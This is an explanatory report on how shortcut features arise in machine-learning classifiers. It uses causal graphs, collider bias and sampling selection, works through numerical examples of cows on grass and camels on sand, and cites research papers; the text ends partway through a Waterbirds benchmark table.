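# Causal graphs of shortcut features: labels that cause their features, and correlations made by sampling

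## Classifiers, training samples and causal graphs

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. In machine learning, it learns its rule from labeled examples. A shortcut is a part of the input that predicts the label in those examples but may not predict it elsewhere. One account of where shortcuts come from uses causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. These graphs show how the label, the parts of the input and the way the examples were collected depend on one another.

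The usual illustration is a set of photographs of cows and camels. The label Y is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, C is the animal's shape in the photograph, and Z is the background, either grass or sand. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used the case as a thought experiment. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, and a neural network trained on the pictures fails on easy photographs of cows on sandy beaches because it labels green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already shown a similar failure in a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal.

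### What ordinary training minimises

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take n photographs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and a loss ℓ that grows as a prediction gets worse. ERM picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss on the sample:

f̂ = argmin over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A common choice is the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The formula contains only photographs and labels, with no term that distinguishes the animal from the grass, so a predictor can lower its loss by using either.

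*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) states the strict form of the assumption behind ERM, which is that the training cases are drawn independently from one distribution and the cases the classifier is later used on come from that same distribution. Engineers check a trained classifier by setting some labelled photographs aside before training and measuring accuracy on them afterwards. This test can detect a classifier that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut.

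Suppose half the photographs show cows and half show camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. The background rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is then right on 90% of the training photographs, and on about 90% of the held-out photographs, which come from the same collection. Suppose a shape rule is also right 90% of the time, failing when an animal is too distant or too well hidden for its outline to help. Both rules then get about the same held-out score. On photographs from a coast where only 10% of the cows are on grass and 10% of the camels on sand, the background rule scores 10%, far worse than tossing a coin. The shape rule still scores 90% there if outlines are as legible as before.

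In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once the positions changed. It had learned to classify by position, which no number of test pictures with the original arrangement could have revealed.

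Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually shuffle their data before dividing them into training and test sets. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, whose makers mixed the writers so that the two sets would look alike. Shuffling makes the sets more similar, but it also discards information about how the sources of the data differ. Researchers would need that information to distinguish stable patterns from those that hold only in some sources.

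A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the joint distribution in use. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of one such shift on photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten camera locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations. The error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Background does not obviously explain all of it either. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the new locations was still more than twice as high. A new location changes the camera and the light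 as well as the scenery. In the example of the cow on the beach, only the pairing of animal and background changes. Describing that kind of change exactly requires a way to state which variables depend on which.

### Arrows, interventions and three patterns

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An arrow from Y to C means that changing Y can change C, but changing C does not change Y. Much of the graph's information is in its missing arrows, each of which means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

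An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the graph, it deletes the arrows that point into that variable and leaves all other arrows and probabilities unchanged. *Causality, mediation and time* follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in calling this surgery. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In the sample above, 90% of the photographs with sand show camels. If we edited every photograph so that the background was sand, the share of camels would stay at 50%, because changing the background does not change the animal.

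To condition on a variable is to consider only cases that share a value of it, or to make an equivalent statistical correction. *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* lists three ways to do this: restricting the sample, splitting it into strata and adjusting in a regression. Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given a third, M, when

P(A, B | M) = P(A | M) · P(B | M)

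Once M is known, B adds nothing to a prediction of A. Whether this holds depends on how the arrows run between the three variables. There are only three basic arrangements, which Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026) set out in their tutorial, *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*.

In a chain, A → M → B, A affects B through M. Rain makes grass grow, and good grass raises a herd's milk yield, so yields tend to be higher in wet years. Among years with equally good grass, this association vanishes, provided that rain affects yield only through the grass.

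A common cause, A ← M → B, also produces an association. Children with bigger feet know more words, because age increases both. Among children of the same age, shoe size doesn't predict vocabulary. Conditioning on the middle variable therefore removes the association, as it does in a chain, so a chain and a common cause can produce the same pattern in the data. Zhu and colleagues note that an algorithm may be unable to distinguish between such structures. Someone who draws an arrow in one direction is often relying on knowledge of the subject rather than the sample.

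In the third arrangement, A → M ← B, M is a common effect of A and B. Statisticians call M a collider because two arrowheads meet there. A and B are independent at first, and conditioning on M here has the opposite effect from before, making them dependent. The statistician Joseph Berkson described this result for hospital patients in 1946, and it is now called Berkson's paradox.

*Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives a teaching example in which medical students look for an association between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are assumed to be unrelated. Half the students read the charts of 10,000 randomly chosen patients and find a risk ratio of 1.0, meaning that arthritis is as common with gout as without it. The other half save time by reading only the charts of rheumatology clinic patients. They find a ratio below 1.0 and conclude that gout may protect against arthritis. The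 counts below are invented to fit this example. Each disease affects 10% of the patients, and the clinic sees everyone with either disease, plus one in nine of the rest, who come with other complaints.

| Patients | With arthritis | Without arthritis | Share with arthritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charts, gout | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| All charts, no gout | 900 | 8,100 | 10% |
| Clinic only, gout | 100 | 900 | 10% |
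| Clinic only, no gout | 900 | 900 | 50% |

The row for gout is the same in both samples, but the comparison group changes. A clinic patient without gout must have come for some other reason, often arthritis. So the risk ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.2, although neither disease affects the other and every chart is accurate.

The sign of the association depends on the admission rule. If the clinic took only patients with both diseases or with neither, gout would look like a perfect predictor of arthritis. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* explains that conditioning on any descendant of a common effect can have the same result as conditioning on the effect itself, so a sample of people who hold a prescription from the clinic would mislead the students too.

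The three patterns extend to longer paths, which carry no association between the variables at their ends if they are blocked at any point. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or on a common cause blocks the path. A common effect blocks the path unless one conditions on it or on a variable downstream of it.

### The graph for shape, background and label

The graph for the photographs has four variables: the label Y, the shape C, the background Z and the photograph itself, X. An arrow runs from Y to C, because the kind of animal determines its shape (whether labels produce features in this way varies from task to task). Arrows run from C and from Z to X, because the photograph shows both. Between Y and Z there is a dashed link, which records that the two are associated and leaves open why:

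Y → C → X ← Z, with a dashed link between Y and Z

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) draws this graph for images, with the object in the foreground as the label. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses it for text. In one of the paper's examples, the input is a short biography and the label is the person's occupation. The job description reflects the label, and the shortcut is gender, which shows in names and pronouns.

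The dashed link can stand for different things. Makar and colleagues assume that neither variable causes the other, so intervening on either the background or the label would not change the distribution of the other. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three sources: the label may cause the shortcut, an unobserved common cause may produce both, or the way cases entered the sample may have made them correlated.

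One consequence holds for all of these sources. Two paths connect C and Z. The path through the photograph, C → X ← Z, has a common effect in the middle and is blocked. The other path leaves C against the arrow from Y, passes through Y and goes on to Z by whatever the dashed link stands for. Since the arrow between Y and C points away from Y, Y can be a common cause or a chain link on this path but never a common effect, and conditioning on Y blocks it. Hence

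P(C, Z | Y) = P(C | Y) · P(Z | Y)

Shape and background are unrelated among cows and among camels, but strongly associated in the sample as a whole. If 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels in the numerical example have a cow-like outline, then that outline and grass occur together in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the cow photographs and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the camel photographs. They therefore occur together in 41% of the whole sample, compared with the 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% expected if they were independent.

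The equation is an assumption about the world, and it can fail. A cow is more likely to have its head down on grass, where it can graze, than on a beach, and lowering its head changes its outline. The graph would then need an arrow from Z to C, and the two would no longer be independent within each class.

Where the graph does hold, it separates what can change from what cannot. The joint distribution splits into four factors:

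P(Y, Z, C, X) = P(Y) · P(Z | Y) · P(C | Y) · P(X | C, Z)

Makar et al. and Matton et al. let the factor P(Z | Y) vary freely between training and use and hold the other three fixed. The resulting set of distributions, the shift family, represents the range of conditions in which the classifier may be used. P(Z | Y) is only a table of frequencies here, and writing it down does not imply that labels cause backgrounds. The family includes the coast with its cows on sand, but not a country with a new breed of cow, because P(C | Y) would change there.

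A stable feature is a part of the input whose distribution given the label is the same in training and in use. A shortcut feature is a part of the input that predicts the label in training but whose association with the label can change. Both definitions concern the data. The graph alone cannot show whether a particular network relies on the background.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, but a background that matches the label nine times in ten does help predict it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues against judging spuriousness by the strength of a correlation, since even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The same survey found researchers using "confounder" to mean a shortcut, although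 a confounder in the strict sense is a common cause of two variables, and the grass behind a cow causes neither the cow nor its shape. The survey also stresses that the task determines which features are relevant. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, for example, the grass would be relevant and the cow would be a shortcut.

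## Labels that cause their features

A classifier predicts a label from a photograph. In the graph for cows and camels, the arrows run the other way, from the label to the shape to the photograph. Predicting a cause from its effects is called anticausal prediction, and predicting an effect from its causes is called causal prediction. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues set out this distinction in a working paper, *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011), and developed it in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012).

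Both papers use the example of handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and this intention causes a hand movement that leaves an image of a 7. A program that reads the digit has to recover the intention from the image. The authors admit that predicting a cause from its effect may seem unnatural, but they consider it ubiquitous in machine learning.

### Why a cause and its mechanism can change separately

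Schölkopf and colleagues call the conditional distribution P(effect | cause) the mechanism, and they assume that it is independent of P(cause). By this they mean that neither distribution contains information about the other, and that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. The cause and effect themselves can still be related. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may be much the same, so a model of the machinery could carry over from one species to another.

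For the photographs, P(Y) is the mix of animals and P(C | Y) describes what each kind of animal looks like. A farmer who sells half the herd changes the first and leaves the second alone. The probability that a classifier needs, P(Y | C), depends on both through Bayes' rule:

P(Y | C) = P(C | Y) · P(Y) / P(C)

Suppose again that 90% of cows and 10% of camels have a cow-like outline. In a collection that is half cows, an animal with that outline is a cow with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If 10% of the animals are cows, the probability falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%, even though cows look the same as before.

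In causal prediction, by contrast, the features X cause the label Y, so P(Y | X) can stay the same while P(X | Y) changes. Suppose readers vote 80% of detailed product reviews helpful and 20% of brief ones. If the share of detailed reviews falls from 50% to 20% and readers vote as before, P(helpful | detailed) stays at 80%, but P(detailed | helpful) drops from 80% to 50%. Using a probability from one setting in another therefore requires knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. For anticausal problems, where Y causes X, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling P(X | Y) first and then applying Bayes' rule with the new class proportions.

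The group also checked a consequence of the assumption. Semi-supervised learning adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set, which improves the estimate of P(X). If X causes Y, P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so the extra inputs should not help. They may help if Y causes X. The group sorted published results by causal direction and ran no new experiments. On seven regression data sets judged anticausal or confounded by the group, the unlabelled inputs reduced the error every time (p = 0.0156, the lowest possible value for seven data sets in this test). On nine causal data sets, they usually made little difference (p = 0.65).

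The classification results were in the same direction, but only one of the eight data sets in one collection was causal, and only three of the 26 in the other. The authors sorted the data sets themselves, and they call their sorting of the classification data subjective. This is some evidence for a tendency, but it hardly shows that mechanisms are independent in general.

P(Y) and P(C | Y) can change together. For example, a screening programme that invites healthy people for scans lowers the share of patients who have a tumour and also catches tumours while they are small.

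The independence assumption makes it reasonable to change one distribution without the other, but it doesn't determine which one will change. The shift family for the photographs lets P(Z | Y) vary and holds P(C | Y) fixed, a choice based on knowledge of animals and cameras.

### Which way the arrow points

The causal direction can differ between two labels for the same text. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) takes its examples from online reviews. A reviewer writes the text to explain a star rating, so predicting the rating from the text is anticausal. Other users read the review and vote on whether it helped them, so predicting the votes from the text is causal.

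The reviewer's opinion may cause both the stars and the text, which would make the pair confounded rather than strictly anticausal. Schölkopf and colleagues put the two cases in one category because P(Y | X) can depend on P(X) in both.

MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for testing language understanding. Each pair's label records whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The annotators were instructed to write text that reflected a desired label, so Veitch and colleagues class the task as anticausal, meaning that the label causes the text. If the annotators had instead judged existing pairs, the text would have caused the label, but the resulting data might have looked no different.

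Other assignments are more debatable. Grunenwald and colleagues treat a news article's topic as an effect of its wording, and a film's genre as a cause of the wording of its plot description. They argue that an article's content determines its category, whereas genre influences a description's vocabulary and style. But a sports desk assigns a match report before anyone writes it, so the topic can come before the text, and a person could assign genres after reading the plot descriptions. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the distinction "somewhat vexed" because the writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have had to read the text to choose it.

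Even for handwritten digits, papers disagree about whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) converts digit images into networks of image patches and describes one part of each network as "causal" because it determines the label. The colour of the rightmost patches only correlates with the label. The disagreement with Schölkopf and colleagues mostly disappears if the digit the writer intended and the digit a reader sees are treated as separate labels. Adding a stroke that makes a 1 look like a 7 changes the digit a reader sees without changing the one the writer intended.

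Coloured MNIST, a standard test for shortcut methods, is built so that a digit's shape is a cause of its label and its colour is an effect of the label. As *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes it, the task has two classes, digits 0–4 and digits 5–9, and the makers flip each label with probability 0.25 before they colour the digit red or green. The colour depends on the label after flipping, which is also the label the classifier must predict.

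In medical imaging, the causal direction between scan and label depends on how the scan is labelled. A tumour causes a shadow on the scan. If the label comes from a biopsy, it records the disease independently of the scan, so predicting the label from the scan is anticausal. But if the label is a radiologist's reading of that scan, the scan causes the label.

Photographs that annotators label afterwards are like the radiologist's scans. The animal causes the image, and the image causes the recorded label. If the annotators make no mistakes, the recorded label always matches the animal, so replacing the animal with the label in the anticausal graph doesn't change any of the probabilities.

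Labeling mistakes matter when they depend on the background. Suppose a dataset has photographs of 100 cows and 100 camels, nine in ten of them on their usual background. One animal in ten, regardless of kind and background, is too far away to identify, so the annotators label those photographs "cow" if they see grass and "camel" if they see sand. They mislabel 2 of the 200 photographs. On the coast, where only one animal in ten is on its usual background, they would mislabel 18 of 200 by the same method.

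The errors also break an equation that the anticausal graph implies, because shape and background are independent given the animal but not given the recorded label. Among the training photographs with the recorded label "cow", 90% of those with a clear outline show grass, compared with 100% of those with an unclear one. A classifier scored against such labels also scores higher if it copies the annotators' use of the background.

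The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* draws another graph, for pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. A bird's characteristics cause both its habitat and its classification as a waterbird, so the relevant feature is the common cause that links the background to the label. This graph suits a category that people define by appearance and abilities, whereas an arrow from the label to the features suits a species, which exists before anyone looks at it.

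### When no feature causes the label

A common method for prediction under changing conditions uses only the causal parents of the label, which are the variables with an arrow directly into it. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that this method leaves no features to use when the label causes all of them. (Some data sets do contain causes of the label, such as a patient's smoking history.) With no inputs, a predictor for the balanced collection of cows and camels can only return 50% for every photograph, even though a rule based on shape is right 90% of the time.

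The recipe makes sense when any variable except the label can be changed arbitrarily, and Jiang and Veitch trace it to work that allows such interventions. An intervention could, for example, dress camels up as cows, which would make the outline worthless. A direct cause of the label remains informative after an intervention because the mechanism that turns it into the label is still in place, whereas intervening on an effect of the label cuts the arrow that made it informative.

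Jiang and Veitch allow much less to change. In their graph an unobserved variable U influences both the label and Z, and only the distribution of U differs from one setting to the next:

Pᵉ(X, Y, Z) = ∫ P(X, Y, Z | U) dQᵉ(U)

Here e indexes the setting, and Qᵉ is the distribution of U in that setting. Once U has taken its value, everything that follows works the same way in every setting. In the cow example, U might be the region, which affects both which animals people keep and what the ground looks like. According to the paper, this smaller set of shifts leaves a larger set of predictors valid, including predictors that use effects of the label. Those predictors must depend only on the part of the input that Z does not affect.

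Neither shape nor background causes the label. They differ in whether their link to the label persists across the shifts under consideration, so stability is relative to a set of shifts. If the set included camels in costumes that changed their shape, shape would become a shortcut too.

### Three readings of "not causal"

Researchers often describe a spurious correlation as one that is not causal. In an anticausal problem, "not causal" can mean at least three things, and which features count as spurious depends on which meaning is used.

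| Feature | Does it cause the label? | Does an arrow join it to the label? | Can its link to the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | No | Yes, from the label | No |
| Background tied to the label by a common cause or by sampling | No | No | Yes |
| Background that the label produces | No | Yes, from the label | Yes |

In the weakest sense, a feature is "not causal" if it does not cause the label. The feature in every row meets this definition, so the definition cannot distinguish a shortcut from a stable feature.

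A stricter reading is that no arrow joins the feature and the label in either direction. Veitch and colleagues use this reading when they write that a predictor may rely on a part of the input with "no causal connection" to the label. In one of their examples, about film reviews, genre is the shortcut. Fans of romantic comedies may rate all films higher than horror fans do, so a review that mentions a romantic lead is more likely to have a high rating. Changing the rating would not change the genre, and changing a film's genre need not change what a given viewer thinks of it. This reading separates shape from background only when no arrow runs from the label to the background.

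In many shortcuts, the label helps to cause the feature. Cows stand on grass partly because they eat it and farmers lead them to it, so the kind of animal helps to determine the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations world-induced, in contrast to those that come from the way people collected the data. The negation words in MNLI may be another case. Sentences with "not" are much more likely to carry the label "contradiction", plausibly because annotators who had to write a contradiction could do so quickly by negating the original sentence.

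The third reading covers these cases: the label produces the shortcut, but how strongly it does so varies with the environment. A synthetic data set in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reduces this to a few symbols. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features copy it with occasional errors:

C = Y · R(0.75) and Z = Y · R(βₑ)

R(p) is a random sign that equals +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The stable feature C agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The shortcut Z agrees 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. Both features are effects of the label, and their equations have the same form except for the subscript on β, which marks Z as the shortcut. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 9.9% in the test environment, about what a rule that copies Z would score.

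Grunenwald and colleagues compared their three sources of a shortcut by building a version of each of three text-classification tasks for every source. For the shortcut caused by the label, they inserted a class-specific token before common words such as "the" and "of". The token matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test. Models trained in the ordinary way lost accuracy in all nine combinations when the researchers reversed the shortcut. On film genres with the inserted token, for example, accuracy fell from 81% to 15%. The shortcuts were artificial and the tests extreme, but the results make it hard to justify restricting the word "shortcut" to features that have no arrow from the label.

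### Definitions of "spurious"

Veitch and colleagues start from a variable Z that an analyst thinks should not influence the prediction, and they split the input according to its causal relations with Y and Z. In an anticausal problem, one part responds to Y but not to Z, another responds to Z but not to Y, and a third responds to both. The animal's build belongs to the first part and the visible grass to the second. Posture belongs to the third if cows lower their heads to graze. The authors call the association between Y and Z purely spurious when

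Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z

The symbol ⊥ between variables means "is independent of", and X_Z^⊥ is the part of the input that Z does not affect. Once the animal's build and the background are known, the rest of the photograph must give no further information about the label. The basic graph for cows and camels satisfies this condition because the photograph depends on the label only through C and Z.

Posture can violate the condition. If cows graze more than camels do, a lowered head on grass is evidence for a cow even to someone who already knows the animal's build and the background. Discarding everything Z affects would then discard useful information along with the shortcut. Veitch and colleagues write that each analyst has to judge, for each use, whether a given dependency is spurious, and they do not claim that their condition settles every case.

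Eisenstein uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to compare two other criteria. The first is informativeness. Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a word is spuriously correlated with the label if the word alone shifts the label's probabilities. The second is invariance, which holds if changing only the word would not change the label. In the toy grammar, the text causes the label, and each sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a verb phrase ("was not") and a description ("too greasy").

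The grammar links food and opinion through a parameter α between −1 and 1. Pizza with a positive opinion and sushi with a negative one each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two pairings each have probability (1 − α)/4. At α = 0.8, 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label as well as grass predicts cows. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a finished sentence doesn't change the opinion, so the label is invariant to the word. The correlation would reverse if the reviewers disliked pizza.

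The criteria can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose half the positive sentences contain "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split equally between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses it. Gardner and colleagues' criterion would not count either word as spurious, although both are essential to the meaning. In ordinary text, such perfect balance is very unlikely, and nearly every word will be informative to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, and that no definition works without knowledge of the subject.

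He also uses the independence of mechanisms to explain why features that fail a causal test tend to be unreliable. Complex systems usually consist of fairly independent parts, and a change of setting affects only a few of them at a time. For example, how often people praise pizza changes more readily than what "delicious" means.

When the label causes the text, Eisenstein suggests reversing the test by checking whether a feature would change if one changed the label. Replacing a camel with a cow changes the animal's outline. If the background stays the same, the test correctly separates the outline from the background. But if the cow's owner would have taken it to a pasture, the background changes too, and the test no longer tells the two features apart.

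*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* defines stable features without reference to causal direction. A feature is stable if P(Y | feature) is the same in every environment, and unstable otherwise. The definition applies to both causes and effects of the label, but it differs from one that requires P(feature | Y) to be fixed. For example, when the share of cows falls from 50% to 10%, the probability that a cow-like outline belongs to a cow falls from 90% to 50%. Shape is then unstable by the paper's definition, even though cows look the same. If the class proportions do not change, a feature with a fixed P(feature | Y) is stable under both definitions.

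Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut by comparing how a particular model treats two features. They take pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and agree in the other. For each kind of pair, they compute how often the model gives both inputs the same label, minus how often the true labels are the same. This is the score of the feature that differs, and the feature with the lower score is a shortcut relative to the other.

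Suppose shape identifies the animal perfectly and the model uses only the background. Two cows on different backgrounds have the same true label, but the model gives them different labels, so the score for background is 0 − 1 = −1. A cow and a camel on the same background have different true labels, but the model gives them the same label, so the score for shape is 1 − 0 = 1. Background is therefore a shortcut relative to shape. For a model that uses only shape, both scores are 0 and neither feature is a shortcut.

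The comparison can measure reliance, but it makes "shortcut" a broad term. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a perfectly correct feature, any model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to that feature. Their informal description also requires a shortcut to be easy to learn, but the formula does not. The formula also refers to a model, so the grass behind a cow is a shortcut only if a network relies on it, even if grass is strongly correlated with the label in the training data.

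## How sampling bias makes a shortcut predict the label

Cows can be correlated with grass in a set of photographs even if cows and camels stand on grass equally often. This happens when the people who assemble the set prefer some combinations of animal and background to others. For example, a photographer may not take a picture of a cow on a beach, and an editor who wants a picture of a cow may choose one in a meadow.

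Let S = 1 for a photograph that enters the training set and S = 0 for one that does not. If entry depends on both the animal Y and the background Z, then S is a common effect of both, or a collider (Y → S ← Z). Every training photograph has S = 1, so training on the set means conditioning on this collider. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) adds a selection node of this kind to causal graphs and shows how to use the graphs to tell whether a biased sample still allows a consistent estimate of an association. The graph does not give the size or sign of the association that selection adds, which depend on the selection probabilities.

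In this report, "selection" means any rule for including cases in the sample that depends on their properties, including their labels. Some authors use "selection bias" more narrowly. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines one form of it as a change in the mix of inputs that leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, such as when a classifier is trained on photographs of chairs and bikes and tested on paintings of them.

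### The selection formula

Let π(y, z) be the probability that a photograph with label y and background z enters the training set, where z is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. By Bayes' rule,

P(y, z | S = 1) = P(y, z) · π(y, z) / P(S = 1)

The denominator is the overall share of photographs that enter the sample. It is the same for all four combinations of animal and background, so each combination's share of the sample is proportional to its share of the population times its selection probability.

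The odds ratio measures how strongly two yes-or-no variables go together. Here it is the odds of grass among cows divided by the odds of grass among camels:

OR = P(1, 1) · P(0, 0) / (P(1, 0) · P(0, 1))

It is 1 if animal and background are independent, above 1 if cows are on grass more often than camels are, and below 1 if they are on grass less often. To get the odds ratio in the sample, we replace each population share with the corresponding sample share. P(S = 1) then appears twice above the line and twice below it, and cancels:

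OR in the sample = OR in the population × π(1, 1) · π(0, 0) / (π(1, 0) · π(0, 1))

The last fraction is the selection factor. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) proves the same identity for an exposure and a disease, and calls it well known.

If all four probabilities are above zero, the selection factor is 1 exactly when π(y, z) = a(y) · b(z), where a depends only on the animal and b only on the background. Suppose an editor keeps 80% of cows on grass, 40% of cows on sand, 40% of camels on grass and 20% of camels on sand. Cows are twice as likely to be kept as camels on either background, and grass doubles the chance for either animal. The selection factor is 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.4) = 1, so selection adds no association to the sample, although both arrows into S are present. If animal and background were independent before selection, they are associated only among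 the rejected photographs, where the odds ratio is 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.44.

Selection lowers the odds ratio when a cow and grass each add to a photograph's chance of entering the dataset instead of multiplying it. If every photograph has a 20% chance of entering, and a cow and grass each add 30 percentage points, the selection factor is 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64. Jiang and Ding prove that selection always lowers the odds ratio if both properties raise the chance of selection and their effects simply add. To produce a positive association, selection must favour the combination more than the separate effects would suggest. The probabilities in Berkson's hospital examples did this, and two unrelated diseases came out positively associated.

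Such results are useful when nobody knows the exact selection probabilities. Jiang and Ding apply theirs to a study that found an odds ratio of 1.42 between sudden infant death and the mother's use of antibiotics during pregnancy. If both the death and the antibiotics made a family more likely to enter the study, and neither strengthened the other's effect on entry, the odds ratio in the population is at least 1.42.

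### Three ways to collect cows and camels

The table applies the formula to three collections. Each starts from 4,000 photographs, half of them of cows.

| Collection | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, before selection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| No link, typical scenes preferred | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 81 |
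| Real link, before selection | 1,400 | 600 | 600 | 1,400 | 5.4 |
| Real link, typical scenes preferred | 1,260 | 180 | 180 | 1,260 | 49 |
| No link, camels on sand left out | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the first collection, animal and background are independent. The editor keeps 90% of the typical scenes (cows on grass and camels on sand) and 10% of the others. The selection factor is 0.9 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81, and 90% of the cows in the sample stand on grass, which is the familiar proportion. Selection produces all of the correlation without altering any photograph.

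In the second, 70% of the cows and 30% of the camels live on grass. The editor keeps typical scenes with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.3, which gives a selection factor of 9. In the resulting sample, 87.5% of the cows are on grass. A rule that predicts the animal from the background is right on 87.5% of the sample but on only 70% of all the photographs. Removing the selection would therefore weaken the shortcut but not eliminate it. The remaining correlation comes from where these animals live, which may differ in another country.

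The third collection might come from searching a photo library for "cow or grass". The search returns every photo with at least one of the two, so it leaves out camels on sand. In the results, half the cows and all the camels are on grass, which makes grass evidence for a camel. The effect is weaker if the search returns some camels on sand. If it returns one in ten of them, for instance, the odds ratio between cow and grass is 0.1.

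Sampling bias can also create correlations in medical studies. *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations* defines separate odds ratios for the population and the sample, because researchers often test only patients who come to a clinic with respiratory symptoms. People with neither of two viruses are less likely to have symptoms, so they are less likely to be in the study. Two unrelated viruses can then look as if infection with one protects against the other.

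A selection rule can make a shortcut predict the label even when the rule isn't based on the shortcut. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but among horror films only the excellent ones do. Suppose there are 1,000 films of each genre, half of them good, and that 80% of the romantic comedies pass the threshold regardless of quality, along with 40% of the good horror films and 5% of the bad ones. The sample then contains 400 good and 400 bad romantic comedies, but 200 good and only 25 bad horror films. The odds that a film is good were the same for both genres before selection, but in the sample they are 8 times as high for horror films.

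This association disappears if the classifier is used on all films. The class proportions also change, since good films make up 59% of the sample and 50% of the population. Veitch and colleagues restrict their analysis to shifts that leave P(Y) unchanged, so it would cover this example only after the class proportions were corrected.

### Balancing classes and balancing groups

Engineers often balance a training set so that it has equally many examples of each class. This is selection too, with a probability that depends only on the label. Within a class, every photograph then has the same chance of staying, so

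P(z | y, S = 1) = P(z | y)

and the odds ratio does not change either. Epidemiologists rely on this when they recruit every patient with a disease and a small fraction of the healthy. As Jiang and Ding explain, the odds ratio remains correct provided that recruitment of the healthy does not depend on their exposure. For someone who wants to remove a shortcut, the same fact is bad news.

Waterbirds, a common benchmark for shortcut methods, shows how little class balancing does. Its makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds are oceans and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forests. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the numbers of training images:

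| Bird | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

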